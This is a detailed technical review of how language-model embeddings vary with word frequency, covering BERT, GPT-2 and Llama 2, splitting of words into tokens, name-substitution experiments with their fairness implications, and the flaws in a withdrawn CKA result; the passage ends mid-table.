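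Individual tokens still vary a lot around the trend. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira list 34 tokens from the sixth layer of BERT, which they drew at random from across the frequency range. The table groups these tokens by how often they occur in the sample. For the corrected average, each V is multiplied by n/(n − 1) to remove the small-sample bias.

| Occurrences | Tokens | Average V | Corrected average V | Lowest V | Highest V |
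|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 11 | 198 | 198 | *because*, 137 | *once*, 254 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11 | 149 | 150 | *winked*, 81 | *passes*, 224 |
| Under 100 | 12 | 135 | 141 | *wisconsin*, 87 | *elli*, 226 |

The correction closes only a small part of the gap between the rarest and most common groups. But the rarer word *passes*, with 118 occurrences, varies more than *his*, with 94,718 occurrences and a V of 167. The value for *elli* is high, possibly because the token is a fragment of several different names.

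### Split words and a model without a vocabulary

Splitting could affect the whole comparison, because most words that occur fewer than about 10,000 times in BERT's training data have no token of their own. Zhou and colleagues (2021) represented a split word by the vector of its first piece, so *inter* stood for *intermission*. They trained simple classifiers to identify which of 1,000 words a vector represented, using one example of each word. The classifiers got 40% of cases wrong for words that occur more than 10 million times in BERT's training data, but only 3% for words that occur 100 to 1,000 times. They also made fewer errors on split words (4%) than on whole words (17%), even though split words can share a first token, as *intermission*, *interwar* and *interwoven* do. BERT had evidently used the later pieces to change the vector at *inter*. The vectors of rare words therefore seem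 to form tight, distinct clusters even when the words are split, though this doesn't show how the vectors would cluster if the same words had their own tokens.

*Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (Lotz, Salesky and colleagues, 2023) studies PIXEL, a model with no subword vocabulary. Software draws the text as an image and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model learns to reconstruct hidden patches, much as BERT learns to restore hidden tokens. In the version that the paper analyses most closely, each patch contains two characters, so common and rare words are divided in the same way.

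They compared the 100 most common words in Wikipedia with 100 words that occur about 1,000 times each, using 100 different sentences per word. As in BERT, the common words had lower self-similarity, especially in the upper layers. The effect therefore doesn't require a vocabulary that gives common words their own tokens. However, the groups differ in more than frequency, because the 100 most common English words are short and are mostly function words. If the researchers averaged a word's patches to get its vector, as they did in a related test, longer words could look more stable because their vectors average over more patches. They could not run the comparison on the original PIXEL, because its patches do not line up with word boundaries.

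### Zipf's meaning-frequency law

The main rival explanation says that common words vary more because they have more uses. Zipf proposed a law for this too, the meaning-frequency law, which is

m ∝ f^δ,

where m is a word's number of meanings, f is its frequency and δ is about 0.5. At that value, a word that is 100 times as common as another has ten times as many meanings. *Polysemy and brevity versus frequency in language* (2019) notes that Zipf never tested this equation directly. He derived it from his law of word frequencies and a second regularity, which relates a word's number of meanings to its rank. If frequency is proportional to 1/rank, and the number of meanings to 1/√rank, then the number of meanings must be proportional to the square root of frequency.

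Bond, Janz and colleagues (2019) later tested the law using WordNet-style databases for English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Polish, Japanese, Indonesian and Chinese. It worked well in all eight languages for averages over groups of words, but failed badly at predicting how many senses a single word has.

Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the effects of frequency and number of senses on the radius, using 1,253 nouns and verbs with WordNet sense counts. Frequency alone explains 48% of the variance in radius, the sense count alone explains 45%, and the two together explain 58%. Frequency therefore adds about 13 percentage points to the sense count alone, and the sense count adds about 11 to frequency alone. The other 34 points could be due to either, because common words tend to have more senses. Each doubling of frequency goes with an increase of 0.39 in the radius, or 0.26 if the number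 of senses stays the same, which is about 2% of a typical radius of around 12.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that frequency matters in its own right. That would follow if the number of senses fully captured how varied a word's contexts are, but it does so only roughly. Dictionaries can differ widely in how many senses they list for the same word. A count also treats a sense that accounts for 99% of a word's occurrences the same as one that hardly ever appears. And one sense can occur in many kinds of sentence. Ehara gives examples, scoring words by how widely their vectors spread. *Articulate* has 7 senses in WordNet and *mark* has 30, yet *articulate* scores slightly higher. *Debtor* and *colitis* have one sense each, and their scores are about a sixth of *mark*'s or lower.

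With a control variable this imprecise, frequency can seem to have an effect of its own even if it has none. Suppose that frequency has no direct effect on radius, and that a word's frequency, sense count and radius are linked only through its true variety of use, with which they correlate at 0.78, 0.75 and 0.89. In regressions on such data, frequency would still explain 48% of the variance in radius, the sense count 45% and both together about 58%, as in the real data. The regressions therefore cannot show whether frequency has a direct effect, since a model with one could fit the figures just as well.

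### Measuring diversity from the vectors

Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *A New Formulation of Zipf's Meaning-Frequency Law through Contextual Diversity*, do without a dictionary. They treat every difference in context as a difference in meaning and measure how much the directions of a word's vectors vary. From r, the length of the mean of a word's scaled vectors, they estimate how concentrated the vectors are. With d dimensions, the formula is

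κ ≈ r(d − r²) / (1 − r²),

and contextual diversity is v = 1/κ. The closer r is to 1, the closer v is to 0. The restated law is v ∝ f^α, with a positive α if common words are more diverse.

They tested it on the final layer of BERT-large, using words that occur more than 100 times and averaging over groups of 100 words of similar frequency. The law held in two English and two Japanese collections, and in Bible translations in 24 languages. It also covered function words and inflected forms, which the dictionary studies had to leave out. In a collection of American texts from the 2000s, α was 0.056, so v is about 29% higher for a word that is 100 times as common. The dictionary version of the law predicts ten times as many meanings for the same difference in frequency. The correlation between v and the number of WordNet senses is 0.42, so v is related to senses but is far from a count of them.

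This is good evidence that common words vary more across a large vocabulary, but it is not independent evidence about the cause, because v comes from the same vectors whose variation needs explaining. If a model responded more strongly to context for common words, v would rise with frequency even if people used all words in equally varied ways.

Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii also report that random vectors follow the law almost perfectly, with an α of 0.5. This is due to the small-sample bias. The mean of n unit vectors with no preferred direction has a length of about 1/√n, so v is about √n/d. A word that is four times as common therefore has twice the v, even though the vectors contain no meaning. The bias is much smaller in real text. For a word with a self-similarity of 0.40, increasing the sample from 100 occurrences to an unlimited number raises v by less than 2%.

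Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii's experiment with shuffled text comes closer to separating the two explanations. They shuffled all the words in the American collection, which kept each word's frequency but gave all words much the same mixture of neighbours. BERT's earlier training on each word was unaffected, so if that training had made the vectors of common words more responsive to context, those words should still have varied more. But v mostly fell with frequency for words with fewer than about 10,000 occurrences and rose only above that. This suggests the trend in ordinary text depends heavily on the contexts themselves. However, BERT was not trained on shuffled text, and they suspect that it produces partly random vectors for unfamiliar input, especially for rare words.

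In a follow-up, *意味と頻度の関係から探求する言語モデルの特性* (roughly, "Exploring the properties of language models through the relation between meaning and frequency"), Nagata, Imaizumi and colleagues (2026) ran a multilingual BERT on the English Bible. The value of α was 0.042 for the normal text and still 0.028 after shuffling, which shows that shuffling does not always reverse the trend. This evidence is weaker, because the Bible is only about a hundredth of the size of the American collection. Putting different words in the same grammatical sentences would be a better test than shuffling, because the model would then see normal text.

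### Comparing two particular words

All these trends are averages, and it is much harder to show that one particular word varies more than another. Ehara's permutation test is meant to do this, after first aligning the two words' average directions. Ehara applied it to pairs of words from the British National Corpus, using ModernBERT, a more recent BERT-type model. The words in each pair were at most ten places apart in a ranking by spread. Ehara assumed that words this close do not really differ, so any significant difference would be a false positive.

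The 32.5% reduction in false positives comes from the pairs exactly ten places apart. Among 300 such pairs, the ordinary test found a difference in 12 and the aligned test in eight. The two words had different numbers of WordNet senses in five of the 12 pairs and in five of the eight, so alignment seems to have removed only false positives by this standard too, though the numbers are small. Of the other nine distances, alignment reduced false positives at two, increased them at one and left them unchanged at six.

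Alignment also makes real differences harder to detect. In a second experiment, Ehara compared words 100 places apart in frequency rank and assumed that they differ. With ModernBERT, the ordinary test detected 9.0% of these differences and the aligned test 6.2%. With a Japanese BERT, the figures were 9.0% and 4.6%. The threshold allowed 5% false positives, so the aligned test did little or no better than chance. A rank difference of 100 is small in a large vocabulary, and a difference between *the* and *colitis* would be far easier to detect. Still, a word's frequency alone is a weak predictor of how much its vectors will vary, which agrees with what Bond and colleagues found for senses.

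### Model size and decoder models

The trend disappears in small models. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii repeated their measurement on six sizes of BERT:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | α | Correlation of v with WordNet senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 | 0.056 | 0.42 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 0.060 | 0.47 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | −0.00006 | 0.31 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | −0.008 | 0.25 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | −0.030 | 0.12 |
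| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | −0.037 | −0.05 |

In the three smallest models, rare words vary more than common ones. BERT-medium shows no overall trend, but it follows the law for words with more than 1,000 occurrences. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that small models use their limited capacity on common words, so they give a rare word very different vectors in contexts that differ only superficially. BERT-large shows a milder form of this, with v somewhat higher than the overall trend predicts for words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences, particularly in nineteenth-century texts and the writing of English learners. Low self-similarity can therefore also mean that a model handles a word poorly.

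Part of the excess variation could come from splitting words into pieces. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii keep the first piece of each split word, and a piece such as *inter* occurs in the contexts of many different words. They report similar results when they include later pieces, but that does not test this possibility, because later pieces also belong to many words.

The results for GPT-2 depend on the method. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii found a slightly negative α and a very poor fit in GPT-2 medium, which has about as many parameters as BERT-large. The law reappeared in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. They attribute the difference from BERT mainly to the inability of an autoregressive model, or decoder, to use the words after the current one. Yet Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that V rises with frequency in GPT-2 medium too. They measured distances in several layers, whereas Nagata and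 Tanaka-Ishii used only directions in the final layer. In the smaller GPT-2 that Timkey and van Schijndel studied, one to three dimensions largely determine the cosines in the final layer. The missing trend in GPT-2 medium may therefore be due to anisotropy rather than to how the model handles rare words.

Very few measurements of this kind have been made on larger decoders, although these are now the dominant type of language model. The main results come from Nagata and Imaizumi's group, who studied Llama 2 on English text and Swallow, a Japanese model, on Japanese literature. Both models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot take these measurements on the strongest current models because the developers do not release the weights.

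In both 7-billion-parameter models, the relation between frequency and diversity has a sharp bend, which Nagata and colleagues call a hinge. For less common words, v rises with frequency about as slowly as in BERT and GPT-2 XL. For the most common words, it rises far more steeply, with an α of 0.87 above 5,000 occurrences in Llama 2 and 0.93 above 20,000 in Swallow. At 0.87, a tenfold increase in frequency multiplies v by more than seven. Small-sample bias cannot explain such a steep rise, because it gives an α of 0.5 at most. The two models are not independent cases, though, because Swallow was made by training Llama 2 further.

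Nagata and colleagues first looked for a linguistic explanation, but the bend does not separate function words from content words, since *people*, *new* and *think* appear at around rank 100, well within the steep part. They hypothesise that training reduces the total loss most by representing common words in detail, so the model uses many dimensions for them and fewer for rarer words. If so, the bend should move towards rarer words as models grow, and the vectors of common words should occupy more dimensions. They have not yet tested either prediction.

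Some of the variation in the top layers of Llama 2 may come from predicting the next word rather than from how the model has interpreted the current one, since many different words can follow *the*. Repeating the measurement in the middle layers, with standardised vectors, would help show how much of the hinge remains.

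## Experiments that put different names into the same sentences

In ordinary text, the vectors of *the* may vary more than those of *colitis* simply because people use *the* in more kinds of sentence. Testing both words in the same sentences would remove this difference, but hardly any sentence makes sense with either word. First names are much easier to swap. *I saw Taylor last week* is just as natural with *Latisha*, so researchers can put a common name and a rare one into the same sentences. If the common name's vectors still vary more, the choice of sentences can't be the reason.

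Names placed in the same test sentences still appeared in different sentences in the training text. A model has seen common names more often than rare ones, and usually in more kinds of context. *Jordan*, for example, is also a surname, a country and a river. Common names could therefore vary more either because the model has seen them more often or because it has seen them used in more ways.

### A thousand sentences about Taylor

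Wolfe and Caliskan ran the largest experiment of this kind. They took first names from US mortgage records, which include each applicant's self-reported race, and matched them with birth records from 1990, which left 3,757 names. They collected 1,000 Reddit passages containing *Taylor*, a name that parents gave to 7,258 girls and 6,577 boys in 1990. They discarded passages about celebrities such as Taylor Swift and replaced *Taylor* with each of the other names.

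Every name appears in the same 1,000 passages, so each name's self-similarity is an average over the same 499,500 pairs of passages. Rare names therefore cannot look stable because of small samples. Every name also comes first in a passage equally often, which matters because GPT-2 gives tokens in first position almost identical vectors.

They tested BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and the encoder of T5, a Google model that encodes an input text and generates an output text. They counted how often each name appeared in public copies or reconstructions of the training text. Some of XLNet's training text was unavailable, so they used the counts for BERT. They measured the first, second and last layers, as well as a "semantic" layer, the one whose vectors best matched human ratings of how pleasant words are. This was layer 9 of BERT, 7 of GPT-2, 12 of T5 and 5 of XLNet. The table gives the rank correlation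 between frequency and self-similarity.

| Model | First layer | Second layer | Semantic layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −.688 | −.683 | −.693 | −.598 |
| GPT-2 | −.703 | −.681 | −.633 | −.640 |
| T5 | −.523 | −.574 | −.573 | −.573 |
| XLNet | −.763 | −.732 | −.698 | −.649 |

Rarer names have higher self-similarity throughout. T5's semantic layer is also its last. BERT's correlations are about as strong as the .62 correlation between frequency and the spread of a word's vectors in ordinary Wikipedia text, though the comparison is rough because the measures and words differ. The relationship clearly doesn't depend on testing common words in more varied sentences.

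Wolfe and Caliskan observe that most of the weakest correlations are in the last layer and suggest that anisotropy may be responsible. The correlation is weakest in the last layer of BERT and XLNet, but in the semantic layer of GPT-2 and the first layer of T5. Because they use raw cosines, a few dominant dimensions could affect any of the figures. In the last layer of GPT-2, single-token names have an average self-similarity of .810, lower than the .885 that Timkey and van Schijndel found between random tokens, so the results for that layer are weak evidence.

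### Whose names are rare

The experiment was also about fairness, because rare names are more common in some groups of the population than in others. The table shows the median number of times each group's names occur in Wikipedia and the share of those names that are a single token in BERT.

| Group | Names | Median count in Wikipedia | Single token in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White male | 1,216 | 28,455 | 61.9% |
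| Black male | 32 | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| Asian male | 263 | 10,102 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic male | 243 | 8,384 | 32.9% |
| White female | 1,621 | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Asian female | 156 | 5,660 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic female | 189 | 3,372 | 12.2% |
| Black female | 37 | 1,566 | 8.1% |

White male names have the highest median frequency in all four collections of training text. In Wikipedia, it is 18 times the median for Black female names. Black male names come second in all four collections, so the gap between Black and white names depends heavily on gender. However, the two groups of Black names are very small, partly because the list comes from mortgage records and white Americans have had easier access to mortgages.

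Wolfe and Caliskan report that, in every model, white male names are the most likely to be a single token. But their table for GPT-2 gives 54.1% for Black female names and 53.5% for white male names. The first figure may be a misprint for 5.4%, which would be two of the 37 Black female names.

They conclude that models contextualise the names of minority groups less. This is a reasonable inference, since many of these names are rare, but their tables give self-similarity only by frequency and by whether the tokeniser splits the name, not by group.

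The evidence that rare names also have worse associations is much weaker. Among non-white names in BERT, a name's frequency has a correlation of .492 with how much closer its vector is to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, but only with one set of test words. With a shorter set, the correlation is −.021. In the other three models, the correlations range from −.139 to .229 across both sets.

### The overlap between rarity and splitting

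The most serious problem with the experiment is that tokenisers split rare names more often, and split names have higher self-similarity. In each cell below, the first figure is the average for single-token names and the second is for split names.

| Model | First layer | Second layer | Semantic layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .901; .923 | .863; .926 | .772; .840 | .771; .808 |
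| GPT-2 | .761; .855 | .762; .815 | .736; .826 | .810; .974 |
| T5 | .933; .974 | .916; .965 | .702; .769 | .702; .769 |
| XLNet | .848; .915 | .759; .846 | .613; .653 | .863; .926 |

Frequency and splitting overlap even more than their correlations suggest. In BERT, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it has a single token is .835. The maximum possible is .85, because a yes-or-no property cannot correlate perfectly with a quantity that takes thousands of values. This maximum is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of names with a single token, about 0.40 for BERT. BERT therefore gives a single token to nearly all names above a certain frequency and splits nearly all names below it.

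The same formula shows how much of the main result splitting could produce by itself. If frequency made no difference to self-similarity among single-token names or among split names, the correlation between frequency and self-similarity would equal the correlation between frequency and having a single token, multiplied by the correlation between having a single token and self-similarity. Wolfe and Caliskan do not report the second of these correlations, but it cannot exceed the maximum.

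| Model | Names with a single token | Correlation with frequency | Maximum | Most that splitting alone could produce | Reported for self-similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40% | .835 | .85 | −.71 | −.598 to −.693 |
| GPT-2 | 33% | .772 | .81 | −.63 | −.633 to −.703 |
| T5 | 19% | .630 | .69 | −.43 | −.523 to −.574 |
| XLNet | 38% | .792 | .84 | −.66 | −.649 to −.763 |

In BERT, splitting could explain the whole result, but only if almost every split name were more stable than almost every single-token name. In T5, it would still leave much of the result unexplained. It would also leave some unexplained at every layer of GPT-2, though very little at two of them, and at three of the four layers of XLNet. In these models, self-similarity must also vary with frequency among the split names, the single-token names or both.

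This could still be an effect of splitting if the rarest names have the most pieces. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, provide some evidence against that. They counted how often 608 first names appeared in Wikipedia and a collection of books. Single-token names were generally the most frequent, while split names had similar frequencies however many pieces they had. But they chose roughly equal numbers of names of each length in tokens, so the pattern may be different in a full list.

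### Why splitting could make a name look stable

If a tokeniser splits *Latisha* into *Lat* and *isha*, each piece can receive information from the other through BERT's attention in every sentence that contains the name. A single-token name has no such fixed neighbour, so the information it receives from other positions changes with the sentence.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a token's embedding has length 1, and the surrounding words add an update of length 1 that is at right angles to the embedding and unrelated from one sentence to the next. A single-token name then has a self-similarity of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. If *isha* instead takes half of its update from *Lat* and half from the surrounding words, the part that stays the same has a squared length of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, and the part that changes has a squared length of 0.5² = 0.25. Self-similarity rises to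 1.25/1.50 = 0.83, although the model has learned nothing different about the name.

The explanation is slightly different for GPT-2, where each token can draw only on earlier ones, so only *isha* has a fixed neighbour to draw on. However, the top vector at *Lat* is used to predict *isha* in every sentence, while the top vector of a single-token name is used to predict a different next word each time. This probably contributes to the large gap in GPT-2's last layer, where split names have an average self-similarity of .974, but it cannot explain all of it. Wolfe and Caliskan represent a split name by joining its pieces' vectors end to end. If those vectors have equal magnitude, the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of the pieces' own cosines. Even if *Lat* were perfectly stable, *isha* would need a self-similarity of .948 for the name to reach .974, and the top vector at *isha*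 is used to predict the next word just as a single-token name's is.

*From Tokens to Words*, a study of how models assemble words from tokens, supports the idea of a fixed neighbour, at least for the early layers. It measured attention in Llama 2 for 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second token gives much more weight to the first than a single-token word gives to the word before it. The weight then drops by up to 90%, and in later layers it is lower than for single-token words.

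The feed-forward networks supply much of the representation of the whole word. In another test, the researchers split words such as *eating* into *eat* and *ing*, then removed the feed-forward updates that matched the whole word, which were about 5% of the total. The share of words they could identify from the vector at the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

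Busigin and Pinter found this division of labour in twelve models from eight families. They copied the output of one early attention layer from a successfully assembled word into another word's run. This had about eight times as much effect as the same intervention on ordinary pairs of words such as *the cat*. In words with more than two pieces, the middle pieces pass information to the last. Assembly mostly happened in the first 6% to 30% of the layers, which would be roughly the first four in a 12-layer model. The first and second layers in Wolfe and Caliskan's tables would then fall during assembly, and the semantic layers after it.

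Busigin and Pinter also used words without context to fit a simple test that predicts from an early layer whether assembly will succeed. In all twelve models, the test worked almost as well on words in Wikipedia sentences. It worked much less well in deeper layers. They conclude that information from the rest of the sentence has hardly reached the last piece by the time the word is assembled. If so, split names should be very stable in early layers. Some of that stability could persist in later layers, because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

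These studies used decoders, and the words in Busigin and Pinter's study are all normally single tokens, so names that BERT splits into several tokens may behave differently. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence for GPT-2. According to Busigin and Pinter, it found that the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer are suited to assembling words from tokens.

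### Comparisons with models that do not split words

One way to separate the two factors is to compare BERT with a similar model that never splits words. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting*, used CharacterBERT, which builds each word's input vector from its characters. They took pairs of sentences that share a word and trained a classifier to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both, using only the cosine between its two vectors. The training pairs contained only words that BERT keeps whole.

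On split words, the BERT version of the classifier identified only 18 of the 97 pairs with different meanings. The cosines were so high that it classified nearly all the pairs as having the same meaning. Split words also had higher cosines than whole words in a sample with equal numbers of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs. In CharacterBERT, the words that BERT splits had about the same cosines as the others. These words are rare in both models, so this suggests that splitting, rather than rarity, causes much of the gap in BERT.

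However, some of that gap may arise because Garí Soler and colleagues average the pieces' vectors, which can raise self-similarity by itself. Suppose two pieces have the same shared part but unrelated context parts, and each part has a squared length of 1. Each piece then has a self-similarity of 0.50. Averaging leaves the shared part's squared length at 1 but halves the context part's, so self-similarity rises to 1/1.5 = 0.67. Wolfe and Caliskan avoid this by joining the vectors instead.

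Other results suggest that rarity has an effect even without splitting. Garí Soler and colleagues compared different words with each other and found that pairs that BERT splits had higher cosines in CharacterBERT too. Lotz and colleagues found that in PIXEL, the model that reads text as images, less common words had higher self-similarity than the most common ones. They were comparing mostly function words with much rarer words, a far greater difference in frequency than between the nouns and verbs in the sentence pairs, so both findings can be right.

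Lotz and colleagues also found that the less common words were more similar to the average vector of their sentence. This could be because the component that all vectors in a layer share is larger for these words. A larger shared component would raise both their self-similarity and their similarity to the rest of the sentence, even if context changed them as much as it changed the more common words.

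### Later studies of names

Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, use the same formula as Wolfe and Caliskan and call one of their measures self-similarity, but they apply it to pairs of different names. They measure how similar the 200 most common US names are to one another, and likewise the 200 least common, in a GPT-2 model with further training on multiple-choice questions about social situations. In the last layer, the rare names are less similar to one another than the common names are. Jeoung and colleagues take this to mean that the model contextualises rare names less, but the result doesn't show that, because two names can have very different vectors even if neither changes from one sentence to the next.

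In their main experiment, they trained BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa on the task and compared the models' answers when different names were put into the same questions. Accuracy was no different for rare and common names, but answers were slightly less consistent across rare names, with agreement 1.2% to 2.2% higher across common ones. The rare names also tended to be split into several tokens, so this experiment does not separate the effect of frequency from that of splitting either.

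An and Rudinger separated the effect of splitting names into tokens from the effects of race and gender. They used 686 names, up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and number of tokens in BERT. For each name, they recorded how often wrong answers containing particular words misled the model. These records could almost always distinguish two groups of names, even when the groups differed only in the number of tokens or only in race. Single-token names were still more frequent on average, so part of the apparent effect of splitting could be due to frequency.

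*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* also matches names on frequency. It compares 200 pairs of first names, with each pair drawn from the same racial and gender group and matched on length and spelling features. One name in each pair is a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, and the other is split into two or three tokens in all of them. The researchers put the names into descriptions of fellowship applicants, job candidates, patients and borrowers, then measure how strongly an intermediate layer favours adjectives such as *excellent* or *worried*. The results differ systematically between single-token and split names in all four settings. This is better evidence that splitting matters, but the researchers could not observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text, so the single-token names may still have been more common there.

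Neither these studies of first names nor Wolfe and Caliskan report how self-similarity varies with training frequency among single-token names alone. The nearest substitute is *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022), which put 134 country names that are single tokens in BERT into the same 20 sentences, such as *I live in* followed by the country. It measured how similar each country's vector is to those of the other countries, so it compares different names rather than the same name in different contexts.

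More common country names were less similar to the others, and frequency explained 9% of the variance. The expected average cosine is only 0.01 lower for India, which occurs about 505,000 times in the training text, than for Uzbekistan, which occurs about 13,000 times. In ordinary sentences the expected difference is about 0.02, part of which may come from differences between the sentences.

The country-name results show that frequency can affect BERT's vectors even when the names are split the same way and appear in the same sentences. They do not show that context changes the vectors of rare names less. If the vectors of rare names have a larger shared component, the names would be more similar to one another, as Zhou and colleagues found, and their raw self-similarity would also be higher. Wolfe and Caliskan's correlations could therefore partly reflect anisotropy, even among single-token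 names.

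## How far a token moves from its input embedding

Voita and colleagues reported that rare tokens change less than common ones from layer to layer in two of their three models. Wolfe and Caliskan later reported that rare names end up less similar to their initial representations than common names do. The two findings seemed to conflict, but Wolfe withdrew the result on names about a year later, in November 2022, after finding a transposed matrix.

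That mostly removes the conflict, but it doesn't show that rare and common words move equally far. Neither study measured how far a vector moves, even after the code was corrected.

### Change between neighbouring layers

Voita and colleagues trained a translation model, an autoregressive model and a masked model, each with six layers and 512-dimensional vectors. They used the English side of 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs. Their findings were the same with English–French data, with between 2.5 and 38 million sentence pairs, and with different random starting weights.

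To compare two layers, they collected the vectors of the same token occurrences at both and applied projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, or PWCCA. The method looks for one direction in each layer such that the tokens' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a further pair of directions, uncorrelated with the ones it already has, and repeats. If the correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, the similarity of the two layers is

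PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …),

where the weight α is larger for directions that account for more of the vectors. The amount of change is 1 minus this figure.

In the translation model, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones in every layer. The same was true of the autoregressive model, although the gap faded towards the top layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly predict the next token, so the current token's frequency matters less there. In the masked model, rare tokens seemed to need larger changes at the stage where the network rebuilds token identity. Parts of speech made up of frequent words, such as prepositions and conjunctions, generally behaved like frequent tokens, so grammar may explain some of the effect.

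Voita and colleagues also measured how much each token influences the others, by stopping the other tokens from attending to it at a given layer and measuring how much their vectors changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones, and their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the autoregressive model. Some of this is reasonable, because a reader can infer a lot about the rest of a sentence from a rare word such as *axolotl*. But they suspected that overfitting was also involved, because rare tokens were not the most influential ones in the lower layers of the masked model. That model's input contains blanks and random tokens throughout training, which could train it not to rely too heavily on any single token.

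They tested this by retraining the translation and autoregressive models with word dropout, which replaces each input token with a random one 10% of the time. After this change, rare tokens no longer had an extreme influence. How strongly a rare word affects a model therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, not only on how informative the word is.

### What PWCCA leaves out

PWCCA distance ignores any change that a single linear transformation can reproduce for all the tokens. If a layer rotated every vector by 90 degrees, for example, each one would end up far from where it started, but the PWCCA distance would be zero. The distance mostly measures new information, and Voita and colleagues describe it as the amount of information that tokens receive in a layer. Their results for the translation and autoregressive models therefore fit the finding that context affects common words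 more, but they don't show that rare words stay closer to their input embeddings.

The comparison between frequency groups has another weakness. A handful of types can supply 100,000 occurrences of very common tokens, but 100,000 occurrences of rare tokens must come from far more types. The layers mostly preserve the differences between types, which makes the rare group, with its many types, look stable.

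As a one-dimensional example, suppose a group's token positions have variance V and the next layer adds an unrelated update with variance 1. The correlation between the positions before and after the update is then √(V/(V + 1)).

| Group | V | Correlation between layers | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rare types | 9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A few common types | 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The common tokens seem to change more than twice as much, although the updates are the same size in both groups. Using the same number of types in each group, and the same number of occurrences of each type, would remove most of this bias.

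The bias should make rare tokens appear to change less, yet in the masked model they changed more while the network was rebuilding their identity, so that finding is harder to dismiss than the other two. However, adding up the changes between neighbouring layers doesn't give a token's distance from its input embedding, because a later layer can undo what an earlier one did. While the model rebuilds a token's identity, the vector may well be moving back towards that embedding. A rare token could therefore change more than a common one in the top layers and still finish closer to its input embedding.

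### The withdrawn result for names

Wolfe and Caliskan used linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each name, they put its vectors from the 1,000 Reddit passages into the rows of a matrix Y, and the 1,000 initial vectors into a matrix X. The formula is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The standard version first subtracts the mean row from each matrix. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and, like PWCCA, ignores rotations.

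The correlations they originally reported between a name's frequency and its CKA score were:

| Model | First layer | Second layer | Semantic layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .461 | .592 | .702 | .480 |
| GPT-2 | −.299 | .487 | .465 | .242 |
| T5 | .174 | .382 | .513 | .513 |
| XLNet | .623 | .636 | .677 | .338 |

Wolfe withdrew these results, but the abstract of Wolfe and Caliskan's paper in the conference's online archive still gives the .702 figure and the old conclusion.

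Even with correct code, CKA is the wrong tool for this question. Wolfe and Caliskan describe the initial representation as the name's entry in the embedding table, which is the same in every passage. All 1,000 rows of X are then copies of one vector, e. If the code subtracts the mean row, X contains nothing but zeros, and CKA is 0 divided by 0. If it doesn't, the formula becomes

CKA = n²‖ȳ‖²‖e‖² / (n‖e‖² ‖YᵀY‖) = n‖ȳ‖² / ‖YᵀY‖,

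where n is the number of passages and ȳ is the mean of the name's contextualised vectors. The input embedding has cancelled out. A name gets the same score whether its contextualised vectors point along e, at right angles to it or in the opposite direction.

This version of the formula could not have produced the published averages either. If a name's contextualised vectors have about the same length, its CKA score must be at least as high as its self-similarity. Single-token names in the first layer of GPT-2 had an average self-similarity of .761 but an average CKA score of .020.

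Position vectors cannot explain all the scores for single-token names. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each input embedding, so X would vary if the researchers had collected the initial vectors after that step. But X would vary only with the name's position in the passage, so CKA would measure how closely the contextualised vectors track position. T5 and XLNet add no position vectors to the input, yet XLNet's single-token names had an average score of .835 in the first layer.

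The transposition accounts for these figures much better. What follows is an inference from the formula and the erratum, not something that Wolfe reports. With both matrices transposed and a constant initial vector, the formula becomes

Σ(yᵢ·ê)² / ‖YYᵀ‖,

where yᵢ is the name's vector in passage i and ê is the input embedding scaled to length 1. For vectors of equal length, this is the average squared cosine between the contextualised vectors and the input embedding, divided by the root-mean-square cosine among the contextualised vectors themselves. (Subtracting the mean after the transposition would replace the cosines with correlations between the vectors' entries, which usually makes little difference.)

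The faulty code was therefore sensitive to drift by accident, but it also divided by something very close to self-similarity. Suppose a rare name and a common one both have a cosine of 0.5 with their input embeddings in every passage, and that the cosines among their own vectors are 0.9 for the rare name and 0.7 for the common one. The rare name scores 0.25/0.9 = 0.28, and the common name scores 0.25/0.7 = 0.36. The rare name's lower score makes it seem to have moved further, but the score is lower only because the name's vectors vary less. Rare names have higher self-similarity in all four models, so this alone would push the correlations in the direction that Wolfe and Caliskan reported.

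Multiplying the self-similarity back in gives a rough estimate of how far the names moved. The table lists these estimates for BERT, calculated from the published averages. They are ranges because the root-mean-square cosine isn't known exactly. If none of the cosines is negative, this cosine lies between the self-similarity and the square root of the self-similarity.

| BERT layer | CKA, single-token names | CKA, split names | Estimated cosine with input embedding, single-token | Estimated cosine, split |
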